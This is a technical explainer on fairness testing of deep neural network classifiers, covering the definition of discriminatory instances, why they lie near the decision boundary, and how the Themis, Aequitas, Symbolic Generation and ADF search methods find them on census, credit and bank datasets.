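# Gradient-guided and random search for discriminatory test inputs in deep neural networks

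## What a discriminatory instance is, and why it lies near the decision boundary

Fairness testing is software testing that looks for decisions a program would have made differently if the person's gender, race or age had been different. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 100 papers and found that 89% had appeared since 2019, as machine learning spread into hiring, credit assessment and criminal justice. A deep neural network computes its decision through several layers of weighted sums, so it lacks the rules that an engineer could read in a conventional program. Testers instead run it on many inputs and look for decisions that change when only a characteristic such as gender changes.

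Discriminatory instances are usually rare, and most of the research is about finding them efficiently. Since 2020 the leading methods have followed the network's gradients, which show how a small change to an input changes the output. But in *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) found far more of these instances per second by taking random steps around well-chosen starting points instead. Both approaches work because of where the instances lie, which follows from their definition.

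### The definition and its check

The networks in question take in one person's record as a list of features and return a label, such as "grant" or "refuse". Some of the features are protected attributes, meaning that they should not by themselves change the decision. Testers take the list of protected attributes as given, usually from discrimination law. Write n for the values of all the non-protected features and p for the values of the protected ones, so that an input is a pair (n, p), and write D(n, p) for the label. In the definition that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, set down and most later work has kept, (n, p) is a discriminatory instance of D if there is some permitted q such that

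q ≠ p and D(n, q) ≠ D(n, p).

Here q ≠ p means that at least one protected attribute differs. The two inputs form a discriminatory pair, and *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that each is a discriminatory instance. Neither has to be a real person's record. The tester does not need to know which label is correct, because the disagreement is itself the fault.

To check whether a candidate input is discriminatory, a testing program replaces its protected values with each other permitted combination in turn, runs the network on each result, and stops at the first label that differs from the original. If gender is the only protected attribute and takes two values, the check needs one extra run. With two values for gender, five for race and nine age bands, for example, each candidate has 2 × 5 × 9 − 1 = 89 counterparts, and the program must run all 89 to establish that a candidate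 is not discriminatory. Zhang and colleagues give the computation required as proportional to the number of combinations. Each generated candidate checked in this way is one trial.

Group fairness compares rates between populations. Statistical parity, for example, requires that men and women receive the favorable label at the same rate. A network can meet that requirement and still have many discriminatory instances, because it may favor men in some cases and women in others, so that the two biases cancel out on average.

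Under this definition, a network that never receives gender as an input has no discriminatory instances with respect to gender, even though it may reach much the same decisions through features that correlate with gender. Chen and colleagues call the definition causal fairness and list this as a weakness. They contrast causal fairness with counterfactual fairness, under which the tester must also change any features that gender influences. That test is more demanding and needs a causal model, which testers seldom have. The definition also counts only changes of label. If a change of race takes an applicant's score from very good to barely acceptable, and both scores lead to a loan, the change does not count as discrimination. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) instead treats the network as fair only if no change of protected values moves its output by more than a set tolerance.

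A constraint solver can, in principle, determine whether a network has any discriminatory instance. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) joins two copies of the network so that they share the non-protected inputs and have separate protected ones, and adds a final unit that outputs 1 when the two labels disagree. The original network has a discriminatory instance if and only if some input with two different protected values makes the joined network output 1. If the solver works through every case without finding such an input, none exists, but the number of cases can make this very slow. In a simpler version of the method, which starts from 1,500 given inputs and varies only their protected values, the solver found discriminatory instances in 23 of 25 benchmark networks, but on one small credit network it ran for 60,809 seconds and found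 nothing. The search methods are faster but cannot prove that a network has no discriminatory instances.

### The data and the networks

Nearly all the experiments use the same few public datasets, each a table with one row per person.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Records | Protected attributes | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income (also called Adult) | whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | 48,842 | age, race, gender | 4.81 billion |
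| German Credit | good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | age, gender | 8.85 billion |
| Bank Marketing | whether a client will take out a term deposit | 45,211 | age | no count published |
| COMPAS | whether a defendant will reoffend | 6,172 | race, gender | 145 million |
| LSAC | whether a law student will pass the bar | 20,708 | race, gender | 9.2 million |

Du and Chen (2025) calculated the last column in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* by multiplying together the number of values each feature can take. Record counts vary slightly between studies because they clean the data differently; Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used 600 of the German Credit records. By Du and Chen's count, the cleaned census data covers about one in 106,000 possible inputs, so checking only the real records leaves almost all possible inputs untested. The law-school data has 9.2 million possible inputs, few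 enough for a small network to label them all, so search is convenient but not necessary. Search is necessary for datasets like the largest in Du and Chen's collection, which has about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs.

Before training, the experimenters turn every feature into a whole number by grouping ages into bands and assigning codes to occupations and countries. The smallest change a search can make to a feature is therefore one unit. This is a small change for an age band, but it may replace an occupation with a very different one, because the order of the codes is arbitrary.

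The networks are small by present standards. Most studies use six fully connected layers, in which each unit applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. Du and Chen's networks have between 32 and 256 units in each hidden layer and a single output unit. Zhang and colleagues report accuracies of 88.15% on Census Income, 92.26% on Bank Marketing and 100% on German Credit. Wang and colleagues report 84.32%, 89.22% and 78.25% on the same datasets. A perfect score on 600 credit records presumably means that the network was tested on records it had trained on. Networks from different studies may therefore have rather different decision boundaries, even when the stated dataset and architecture are the same.

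### Why discriminatory instances lie near the boundary

The network computes a score for each input and assigns the label from that score. Huang and colleagues distinguish the score from the label, and the geometry depends on this distinction. Let s(n, p) be the score of an input, and let the network give the positive label when the score is above zero. (Many networks output a probability and use one half as the threshold, which is equivalent after a change of scale.) The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero, which is where the label switches.

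Suppose now that (n, p) and (n, q) form a discriminatory pair. One of the two scores is above zero and the other is at or below it, so zero lies between them, and neither score can be further from zero than the two scores are from each other:

|s(n, p)| ≤ |s(n, p) − s(n, q)|.

The left side is the input's distance in score from the threshold, and the right side is the change in score that the protected attribute causes. So an input can be discriminatory only if its distance from the threshold is no larger than that change. If changing gender never moves the score by more than 0.6, every discriminatory instance with respect to gender has a score between −0.6 and 0.6, and a search can ignore all other inputs.

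The inequality is a necessary condition and not a sufficient one, because the change may go the wrong way. A woman's score of 0.5 lies within the band, but if the network gives men with the same record 0.6 more, her counterpart scores 1.1 and both get the positive label. The exact condition needs the lowest and the highest score that any permitted protected values produce for the given n. Call them m(n) and M(n). Then every input with non-protected values n is discriminatory if and only if

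m(n) ≤ 0 < M(n).

The difference M(n) − m(n) is the width of the band at n, and it can vary with n. Du and Chen plotted the output of a network trained on the census data and found that the effect of age depended heavily on marital status and much less on education. Where the protected attribute has a large effect, the band is wide, and inputs farther from the boundary can still be discriminatory. A search may therefore make progress either by bringing the score closer to zero or by moving to a region where the protected attribute has a larger effect.

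If the score does not depend on the protected attribute, then m(n) = M(n) for every n, so the width is zero and the condition cannot hold. Such a network still has a decision boundary with many inputs close to it, but none of them is discriminatory. Huang and colleagues built networks like this by setting the weights on the protected inputs to zero. Their solver confirmed within its limit of 1,800 seconds that two of five had no discriminatory instances, and it ran out of time on the other three.

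This qualifies a common claim in the literature. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an input near the boundary will most likely change its label when its protected value changes, because slight perturbations can mislead a trained network. The assumption is reasonable for a network with a wide band, but the band is narrow in a network that a developer has already made fairer, and most inputs that look close to the boundary are outside it.

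### A worked example

Take a network with one non-protected feature u, a whole number from 0 to 19, and one protected attribute p, equal to 0 or 1. Let its score be

s = 0.5u − 4 + 0.6p,

with the positive label for scores above zero. Around the threshold the scores are as follows.

| u | Score if p = 0 | Score if p = 1 | Labels | Discriminatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.0 | −0.4 | negative, negative | no |
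| 7 | −0.5 | 0.1 | negative, positive | yes |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | negative, positive | yes |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.1 | positive, positive | no |

When u is 6 or less, the labels for p = 0 and p = 1 are both negative, and when u is 9 or more, both are positive, so only inputs with u = 7 or u = 8 are discriminatory. Six of the forty possible inputs have scores within 0.6 of the threshold, including all four discriminatory inputs. The other two, u = 6 with p = 1 and u = 9 with p = 0, are not discriminatory because changing p does not change their labels.

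Uniform random sampling, one of three ways to look for hits, draws u from its range without a starting point and finds a hit one time in ten.

A second searcher starts from a real record, such as one with u = 15, and knows that lowering u lowers the score. Lowering u by one unit at a time, it reaches u = 8 in seven steps. Averaged over all twenty possible starting values, the walk takes 4.7 steps, or 5.7 trials per hit including the check of the starting point, compared with ten for blind draws. Without knowing the direction, a searcher that chose each step by coin toss would have one chance in 128 of getting from 15 to 8 in seven steps. Larger steps can miss the hits. Steps of three go from 15 to 12, 9 and 6 and skip both hits, because each step changes the score by 1.5 and the band is only 0.6 wide. Both members of the pair then cross the boundary together, and Zhang and colleagues give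 this failure as the reason for watching both at once.

The third searcher starts from a hit and takes one step up or down at random. From u = 7, it moves to 8, which is a hit, or to 6, which is not. From u = 8, it moves to 7, a hit, or to 9, a miss. From either start, it finds another hit half the time without using any information about direction.

Real records have a dozen or more features, and most of them matter less than u does here. Add a feature v, a whole number from 0 to 9, with a weight of −0.01:

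s = 0.5u − 4 + 0.6p − 0.01v.

Changing v across its whole range moves the score by 0.09. At u = 7, the score with p = 1 falls from 0.1 to no lower than 0.01, so it stays positive, while the score with p = 0 stays negative. The two labels also stay the same at u = 8. Each hit therefore remains a hit at every value of v, and the two hits become twenty. Random draws do no better than before, because there are also ten times as many misses. A searcher that starts at a hit, picks u or v at random and moves it one unit now ends on a hit three times in four. This includes steps past the end of v's range, which return the starting input. With ten features like v, whose weights are so small that together they move the score by less than 0.1, the rate would be 21 in 22.

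Outside the testing literature, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares two ways of flagging applicants whose outcome a protected characteristic has decided. Ranking applicants by the share of the decision that an attribution method traces to protected features did worse than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.265, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to the effect described above, that an applicant far below the threshold can have a large protected share even though changing the protected characteristic would not change the outcome. Ranking by the number of score points that the protected features contribute reached 0.963. That high figure must depend partly on the data, because in the worked example the contribution is 0.6 for everyone and only the distance from the threshold separates hits from misses.

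### How rare they are in trained networks

One input in ten is a high estimate of how common discriminatory instances are. Huang and colleagues estimated the share for their benchmark networks by drawing records from the dataset and giving each a random new protected value. The share ranged from 0.78% to 2.48% for race in twelve census networks, from zero to 1.42% for age in eight bank-marketing networks, and from zero to 2.07% for sex in five credit networks. These estimates are too low for attributes with more than two values, because a single random replacement can miss the value that would have changed the label.

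These figures are also for real records. A search that generates its own inputs draws from a much larger space, where the share may be quite different, so Xiao and colleagues report separate shares for randomly generated inputs and for the original dataset. A network can also have discriminatory instances even if its share in a sample is zero. Four of the bank networks had a share of zero in Huang and colleagues' sample, but the solver found a discriminatory instance in each.

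If 1% of inputs are discriminatory, random sampling needs 100 trials on average to find one. A search that uses the location of the decision boundary can therefore save far more trials than in the worked example.

### Input gradients

For the score in the example anyone can read off which way to move u. For a trained network the same information comes from the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input feature. Zhang and colleagues write it as

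G(x, y) = ∂J(θ, x, y) / ∂x,

where x is the input, y its label, θ the network's weights, and J either the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) or some other function of the output. The standard way to compute it is backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers and gives the rates for all features in one pass. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network in which a feature reaches the output by two routes, one with weights 0.5 and 0.5 and the other with weights 1.0 and 0.2. The gradient for that feature is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45, so raising the feature by one unit raises the output by 0.45.

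The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which to search, and its size shows how much each feature matters. In the worked example, the score has a gradient of 0.5 for u and −0.01 for v. Dividing the score by the gradient gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary. At u = 15 and p = 0 the score is 3.5, so the boundary is 3.5 / 0.5 = 7 steps away in u. This is exact for a linear score, but in a real network the gradient changes along the way, so the estimate is good only over short distances. Finding the boundary point nearest to a given input is an optimization problem. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) calls such points flip points and reports computing one in less than a second on a laptop.

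The size of the gradient can also be misleading. Many of these networks turn the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, which flattens out far from zero. If the output in the worked example were such a probability, its gradient with respect to u would be 0.125 on the boundary and only about 0.014 at u = 15. The sign is still correct at u = 15, but in a deep network the gradient may become too small to be useful. Huang and colleagues list vanishing gradients among the weaknesses of gradient-guided search.

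Backpropagation requires the network's weights, so methods that depend on it are white-box methods. A black-box method uses only the network's outputs. Both kinds can check whether an input is discriminatory, because the check requires only the predicted labels.

### Search in two phases

The walk from u = 15 and the random step from a hit are different tasks, and most methods since 2018 have handled them separately. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) pictured the problem as two points that differ only in gender, shown relative to a classifier's decision boundary. They introduced a two-phase search. The global phase tries to turn seeds into discriminatory instances that are as varied as possible, and the local phase then searches for more near each one.

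Variety depends largely on the seeds. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial* (2022) describes the usual procedure, in which a clustering algorithm groups similar records in the dataset and the search takes a seed from each group in turn. Four clusters and 1,000 seeds are typical settings. The global phase allows each seed about ten steps, which would be enough for the walk in the worked example from every starting point except u = 19.

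The local phase uses most of the trials. Zhang and colleagues allow 1,000 trials around each discriminatory instance from the global phase, so 1,000 seeds can produce about a million candidates. They discard duplicates before counting, and the yield is the number of distinct discriminatory instances per trial. The local phase searches near known discriminatory instances because their neighbors are often discriminatory too. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to robustness. A well-trained network tends to give similar inputs the same label, so a small change made to both members of a pair usually leaves their labels unchanged, and therefore still different from each other.

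Both phases can use gradients but don't have to. The global phase can use them to reach the boundary, and the local phase can use them to pick features that, like v, hardly change the score. In the random local search that Quan and colleagues use, the program picks one non-protected feature at random, adds or subtracts 1, and checks whether the result is discriminatory. If it isn't, the program returns to the last discriminatory instance it found and tries another random change.

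## Themis and Aequitas: random sampling of the input space

The simplest way to look for discriminatory instances is to draw inputs at random from the whole input space and check each one. *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that works this way. Themis was built mainly to measure how common discriminatory instances are, and later studies still use random draws for that. Random draws are a slow way to collect large numbers of discriminatory instances when such instances are rare. Aequitas, which appeared a year later, tried to speed up the collection by searching near the instances that random sampling had found.

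### What Themis measures

Themis treats the program under test as a black box. The user supplies the program, a list of features with their permitted values, the protected attributes to test, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis then estimates what Galhotra and colleagues call the causal discrimination score, the share of all possible inputs that are discriminatory instances, with every combination of feature values counted equally.

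To estimate the score, Themis draws each feature uniformly from its range, checks the resulting input against its counterparts, and repeats. If a share p of the first r draws is discriminatory, the margin of error is

z √(p(1 − p) / r),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. After a minimum number of draws, Themis stops as soon as this margin falls below the one the user asked for.

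Solving for r gives the number of draws an estimate needs. If 3.14% of inputs are discriminatory, about 1,200 draws estimate that share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Narrowing the margin to a quarter of a point takes sixteen times as many draws, about 18,700. The size of the input space does not appear in the formula, so a space of billions of inputs needs no more draws than a space of millions.

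The stopping rule works poorly when hits are very rare. If the first draws contain no hit, p and its margin of error are both zero, so Themis stops at the minimum number of draws with a score of zero that appears exact. But 1,000 draws without a hit rule out only shares above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In the census data's space of 4.81 billion inputs, 0.3% is more than 14 million discriminatory instances.

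Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on twenty classifiers trained on the census and credit data, twelve of them built with methods meant to avoid discrimination. In one of these, a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender, the rates of favorable decisions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender alone flipped the decision for 11.27% of inputs. The score can only grow as the tester adds protected attributes, because every input that was discriminatory before still is. For the same tree, it rose from 11.2% for gender to 52.5% for gender and race, and to 77.2% when marital status was added. When a user asks for every set of attributes whose score exceeds a threshold, Themis therefore saves work by skipping any set that contains a smaller set already over the threshold.

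Galhotra and colleagues also prove that the difference in rates between groups cannot exceed the causal score, but some of their measurements violate this bound. For one logistic regression model, they report a group difference of 8.90% and a causal score of 7.20%. The discrepancy is presumably due to sampling error.

### Base rates, and the draws they imply

Uniform random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how common discriminatory instances are in the sampled space, provided that the number of draws is fixed in advance. Themis's stopping rule biases the estimate slightly downwards, because a run with few early hits stops sooner. A guided search cannot provide such an estimate because it favours regions where discriminatory instances are likely. This is why Zhang and colleagues, whose tool ADF follows gradients, used random sampling to measure how fair their networks were before and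 after retraining. The table gives their figures for the original networks, with the average number of draws needed to find 1,000 discriminatory instances, which is 1,000 divided by the base rate.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Base rate | Draws for 1,000 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | age | 10.88% | 9,200 |
| Census Income | race | 9.75% | 10,300 |
| Census Income | gender | 3.14% | 31,800 |
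| Bank Marketing | age | 4.60% | 21,700 |
| German Credit | age | 27.93% | 3,600 |
| German Credit | gender | 7.68% | 13,000 |

Discriminatory instances are not especially hard to find on these networks. Even in the worst case, about 32,000 random draws produce 1,000 of them. These follow the distribution of discriminatory instances across the input space, whereas those found by a local search cluster around its seeds.

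A base rate is specific to one network and one way of encoding the features. On another neural network trained on census data, 0.35% of randomly sampled inputs were discriminatory for gender, a ninth of the rate in the table. Finding 1,000 such inputs would take about 289,000 draws. The rates in the table are also well above the shares that Huang and colleagues found among real records, though they tested other networks.

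Uniform sampling gives an implausible combination of age, occupation and marital status the same weight as a common one, so a base rate of 3.14% does not mean that 3.14% of actual applicants would get a different decision. Galhotra and colleagues allow for this with a separate measure, apparent discrimination, which is the same score computed over a chosen set of inputs, such as a bank's customers. Its accuracy depends on how well the chosen set represents those customers.

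### How Aequitas searches around a hit

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) kept uniform random sampling as the global phase of Aequitas. If 1% of inputs are discriminatory, 459 draws are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one. Aequitas then starts a local phase from each discriminatory input it finds, with a fixed number of trials.

The local phase of Aequitas uses two sets of probabilities. The first is the chance of choosing each non-protected feature, and all features start out equally likely. The second is the chance, for each feature, that the program lowers it by one unit instead of raising it, which starts at one half. In each trial the program picks a feature and a direction, changes the input, and checks whether the result is discriminatory. Unlike the random local search that Quan and colleagues use, Aequitas starts the next trial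 from the changed input even if that input was not discriminatory, so the search can drift away from the region where the discriminatory inputs are.

Aequitas has three variants, which differ in what they learn from each trial:

- The random variant never changes the probabilities.
- The semi-directed variant adjusts the direction. If lowering a feature gives a hit, or raising it gives a miss, the chance of lowering that feature goes up by 0.001. In the opposite cases it goes down by 0.001.
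- The fully directed variant also adjusts the choice of feature. After a hit it adds 0.001 to the probability of the feature it has just changed, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one.

With twelve features, for example, one hit raises the chosen feature's probability from 8.33% to 8.42%. After 5,000 hits, the equal starting weights account for less than 1% of the total.

Udeshi and colleagues compared the variants with uniform random sampling on six classifiers that predict income from census data, with gender as the protected attribute. One of the classifiers was the neural network with the 0.35% base rate mentioned above.

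| Method | Discriminatory share of generated inputs | Time to find 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 0.35% | 6,157 s |
| Aequitas, random | 2.15% | 760 s |
| Aequitas, semi-directed | 2.39% | 432 s |
| Aequitas, fully directed | 2.90% | 208 s |

Most of the improvement in the share of discriminatory inputs comes from searching near a known discriminatory input. The random variant, which does not learn any probabilities, has six times the share of uniform sampling, and learning both sets of probabilities raises the share by only another third. The times fall by more than the higher shares can explain. Learning helped more on some other classifiers. On a support vector machine designed to be fair, the share rose from 39.4% with the random variant to 70.3% with the fully directed one. Random sampling put the true share for that classifier below 4%, so the success rate of a guided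 search is a very poor measure of how common discrimination is.

### One probability table for every seed

Aequitas sets its probabilities once, before the first seed, and carries them over from each seed to the next. Zhang and colleagues identify this as its main limitation, because the features that matter, and the direction in which to change them, differ between inputs.

In the worked example, the hits were at u = 7 and u = 8, so a search that starts at 7 should raise u and one that starts at 8 should lower it. No single probability of lowering u suits both. The choice of feature causes a different problem. Steps in v from a hit always give another hit, so the fully directed variant becomes more likely to change v. But v has only ten values, so a search that has stopped changing u can find at most ten different inputs around a seed, however many trials it makes.

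Zhang and colleagues tested the fully directed variant on their own networks, with 1,000 draws in the global phase (600 for the credit data) and their usual 1,000 trials around each hit. The trial counts in the table below are calculated from these settings and the number of seeds they report. The last column multiplies the trials by the base rate to give the number of hits expected from uniform random sampling with the same number of trials.

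| Dataset and attribute | Seeds found | Trials | Distinct inputs | Distinct hits | Hits expected from uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 101 | 102,000 | 56,955 | 6,045 | 11,100 |
| Census, race | 95 | 96,000 | 54,734 | 4,737 | 9,400 |
| Census, gender | 37 | 38,000 | 32,148 | 2,930 | 1,200 |
| Bank, age | 43 | 44,000 | 32,870 | 8,949 | 2,000 |
| Credit, age | 175 | 175,600 | 99,560 | 38,479 | 49,000 |
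| Credit, gender | 47 | 47,600 | 33,137 | 4,996 | 3,700 |

In three of the six cases, Aequitas found fewer distinct discriminatory instances than random sampling should have found. All three have base rates of nearly 10% or more, where a local search has less to gain and duplicates reduce the count more. Where discriminatory instances were rarer, Aequitas did better than random sampling, by a factor of more than four on the bank data. Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison themselves, because they left Themis out of their experiments after earlier work had found it much less effective.

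The share of duplicates also rises with the number of seeds, from 15% of the trials with 37 seeds to 25% with 43, 30% with 47, and 43% to 44% with 95 or more. This fits a separate experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave Aequitas one seed after another and found that later seeds added fewer new inputs and fewer new hits. They suggest that the shared probabilities are the likely cause. Neither result isolates that cause, because the datasets differ and any local search will sometimes revisit an input.

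Later tools replaced parts of Aequitas. Perez Morales, Kitamura and Takada (2021) objected in *Coverage-Guided Fairness Testing* that the random global phase gives different results each time it runs. With a base rate of 3.14%, for instance, 1,000 draws will usually give from 21 to 42 seeds. Their tool instead uses combinatorial testing, according to Mamman, Imam and colleagues (2023) in *Search-Based Fairness Testing*. This method chooses inputs systematically to cover many combinations of feature values. Another successor, KOSEI, drops the learned probabilities. Chen and colleagues describe it as changing every non-protected feature of a hit in turn.

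### Symbolic Generation

Symbolic Generation was the main early alternative to random search. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues described it in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018), and the conference version, *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models*, followed in 2019. It adapts symbolic execution, which tests ordinary programs by using a constraint solver to find inputs that take each branch of the code.

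A neural network has no such branches to follow, so Symbolic Generation builds an approximation that has them. It uses LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by running the model on many small variations of the input and fitting a simple model to the results. Here the simple model is a decision tree, and the input's path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "savings below band 2, at least three years in the job, age below band 4". Symbolic Generation negates one condition, and the solver finds an input that satisfies the new list.

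Until the program finds a discriminatory input, it keeps the conditions before the negated one and drops those after it, which takes the search to new regions. To search around a discriminatory input, it negates only one condition and keeps all the others. It chooses a condition on a non-protected attribute in which the tree has little confidence, because such a condition, like v in the worked example, probably has little effect on the prediction. Unlike Aequitas's probabilities, the tree is fitted to each input separately.

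Agarwal and colleagues compared Symbolic Generation with Themis on logistic regression models, using twelve combinations of dataset and protected attribute and up to 1,000 test inputs for each. They first corrected Themis's released code, which counted duplicate inputs. On average, 30.3% of Symbolic Generation's inputs were discriminatory, compared with 6.4% of Themis's. Symbolic Generation found nearly all of its discriminatory inputs by searching around ones it had already found. For gender on one version of the credit data, this search supplied 597 of the 598. Real records were also better starting points than random inputs, as 56 of 500 real credit records were discriminatory, compared with 25 of 500 random inputs.

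Symbolic Generation is slow because it has to generate explanations and run a solver. On Zhang and colleagues' networks, it took between 322 and 2,128 seconds to find 1,000 discriminatory instances, while Aequitas took between 129 and 191, and ADF was faster than both. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented Symbolic Generation because the original code was not public, so some of the difference may come from their implementation.

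## ADF: following the gradients of both members of a pair

ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) adapts its search to each input, as Symbolic Generation does, but uses the network's gradients instead of a slow constraint solver. Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (2020) and reported that it found 25 times as many discriminatory instances as earlier methods. The paper won a distinguished paper award at ICSE 2020, a software-engineering conference. The 2021 version added experiments on text, the only ones in which Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with random changes.

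### Why ADF moves a pair and not a single input

ADF adapts a technique for fooling neural networks. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that the network changes its label. One of the simplest attacks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, computes the gradient G of the loss for the input's label y and moves every feature by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(G(x, y)).

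Here ε is the step size. A higher loss means the network is less confident in y, so the input moves towards the decision boundary.

A tester could attack a record in this way until its label changes and then check whether its counterpart still has the old label, but the counterpart may have crossed the boundary too. Suppose x scores 1.3 and its counterpart x′ scores 0.7, so both have the positive label. One unit of feature A adds 0.5 to both scores. One unit of feature B adds 0.2 to the score of x but subtracts 0.1 from the score of x′. The table shows two steps of three searches, with the score of x listed first.

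| Search | Change per step | After one step | After two steps | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on x alone | A down, B down | 0.6, 0.3 | −0.1, −0.1 | both negative |
| ADF | A down | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, −0.3 | different |
| Search that widens the gap | A down, B up | 1.0, 0.1 | 0.7, −0.5 | different |

The attack lowers B because that lowers the score of x. Lowering B also raises the score of x′, which was the lower of the two, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0. After two steps, the network's predictions for both members have changed, and the attack has found no discrimination. ADF leaves B unchanged because B affects the two scores in opposite directions. The gap stays at 0.6, and after the second step the scores are on opposite sides of zero.

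A single ADF step can still change the score so much that both members cross the decision boundary together, as the steps of three did in the earlier example. ADF changes several features at once, so their effects on the score add up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that steps that are too large can miss discriminatory instances, while steps that are too small may not reach any. They use steps of one unit.

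### The global phase

For each seed, the program goes through these steps:

1. It takes the seed from the dataset, drawing on each cluster of similar records in turn.
2. It checks the input against all its counterparts. If any label differs, it saves the input as a discriminatory instance and goes on to the next seed.
3. Otherwise, it picks the counterpart x′ whose output differs most from that of x.
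4. It computes the gradient of the loss at x and at x′. Call these g and g′.
5. It compares g and g′ for each non-protected feature. If they have the same sign, it moves the feature one unit in that direction. If not, it leaves the feature unchanged.
6. It clips any value that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value and returns to step 2.

After ten rounds without success, the program gives up on the seed.

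Step 3 chooses the counterpart whose score differs most from that of x, which makes the two less likely to cross the boundary together. That counterpart is not always the one nearest the boundary. If x scores 1.0 and its counterparts score 0.5 and 2.0, the program picks the one at 2.0, although the one at 0.5 is likely to cross first. This matters little, because step 2 checks every counterpart in each round.

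The loss in step 4 depends on a label, which Zhang and colleagues define as the record's true label. If that definition is taken literally, raising the loss would push the score of any misclassified record the wrong way, further from the boundary. This would affect about one record in eight in the census data. Using the predicted label avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues describe the step that way for their own version of the search, which lowers the network's confidence in its predicted label.

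### What the sign rule achieves

Zhang and colleagues justify step 5 by their aim of making the outputs of the two members as different as possible. They argue that where the gradients have the same sign, the difference between the gradients is zero. This is probably a local minimum of the gap between the outputs, so moving the feature may widen that gap.

This argument does not hold up. Gradients of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sign but differ by 0.8. If the gradients are equal, a small step changes both outputs by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. This happens in the toy network that Zhang and colleagues use to explain gradients. The network has no activation functions, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs and its gradient is the same everywhere. Both members of a pair therefore have the same gradient, and the rule moves every non-protected feature that affects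 the output without changing the gap, however far the pair moves.

A search that aimed to widen the gap would use the difference g − g′ for each feature. Where g and g′ have opposite signs, one unit of change moves the two losses apart by |g| + |g′|. Step 5 leaves these features out, so ADF never changes B in the table above, even though raising B would widen the gap from 0.6 to 1.2 in two steps.

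Wang and colleagues give a better reason for moving both members. Lowering the network's confidence in the label the two share brings both closer to the boundary, until one of them crosses. In this account, the choice of counterpart creates the gap between them, and the sign rule moves the pair to the boundary. The rule skips any move that would bring one member closer and take the other further away, even when the move would have helped. Zhang and colleagues did not test the rule against a single-input attack on tabular data. They compared ADF with such an attack only on text, where ADF uses a different rule.

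### The local phase

The global phase yields at most one discriminatory instance per seed. Each of these becomes a starting instance for the local phase, which now tries to keep both labels as they are. The program finds a counterpart with a different label, computes both gradients, and gives each non-protected feature i the weight

w_i = 1 / (|g_i| + |g′_i|).

It then picks a feature with probability proportional to its weight, adds or subtracts one unit with equal probability, clips the result and checks it. Features with little effect on either output are the most likely to change. The gradients do not influence the direction of the step.

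In the earlier two-feature example, u had a gradient of 0.5 and v a gradient of −0.01, so their weights are 1 and 50. ADF therefore changes v in 98% of trials, and 99% of trials end on a hit, compared with 75% when the program picks u or v at random. But as with Aequitas, a search that almost never changes u keeps returning to the same few inputs, so the number of distinct discriminatory instances can fall even as the share of successful trials rises.

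The published algorithm does not specify what happens after a failed trial. As printed, it continues from the changed input, but the next trial needs a counterpart with a different label, and a non-discriminatory input has none. Wang and colleagues' version returns to the previous discriminatory instance, as random local search does.

### A census record in both phases

Zhang and colleagues trace one record from the census data, with gender as the protected attribute. It has 13 coded features, of which the ninth is gender (1 for male), the twelfth is hours worked per week and the last is native country:

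- seed: 4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100
- after one round of the global phase: 4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39
- after one trial of the local phase: 4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 39

The seed and its female counterpart have the same label, so the program compares their gradients and computes a direction for each feature:

0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1.

This list contains seven changes, including one to gender, although the algorithm excludes protected attributes. The error does not affect the result, because gender is already at its maximum and clipping restores it. Clipping also cancels the change to the fifth feature, which is already at zero. Changing the other five features produces a discriminatory instance.

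Four of the five features move by one unit, but the country code falls from 100 to 39. The code 100 stands for a missing value, and the highest permitted code is 39, so clipping turns a one-unit step into a drop of 61.

The probabilities that Zhang and colleagues print for the local phase allow a rough estimate of how much this jump mattered, because they are inversely proportional to the summed gradients at the new input. The gradient for country is about 4.7 times the gradient for hours worked, and those for the other three features that changed are between 31 and 68 times the gradient for hours worked. When each gradient is multiplied by the distance moved, the country code accounts for about two thirds of the total change in score. This assumes that the gradients stay the same over the whole distance, which they may not. Even so, the handling of a missing value may have contributed more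 to this discriminatory instance than the one-unit steps did.

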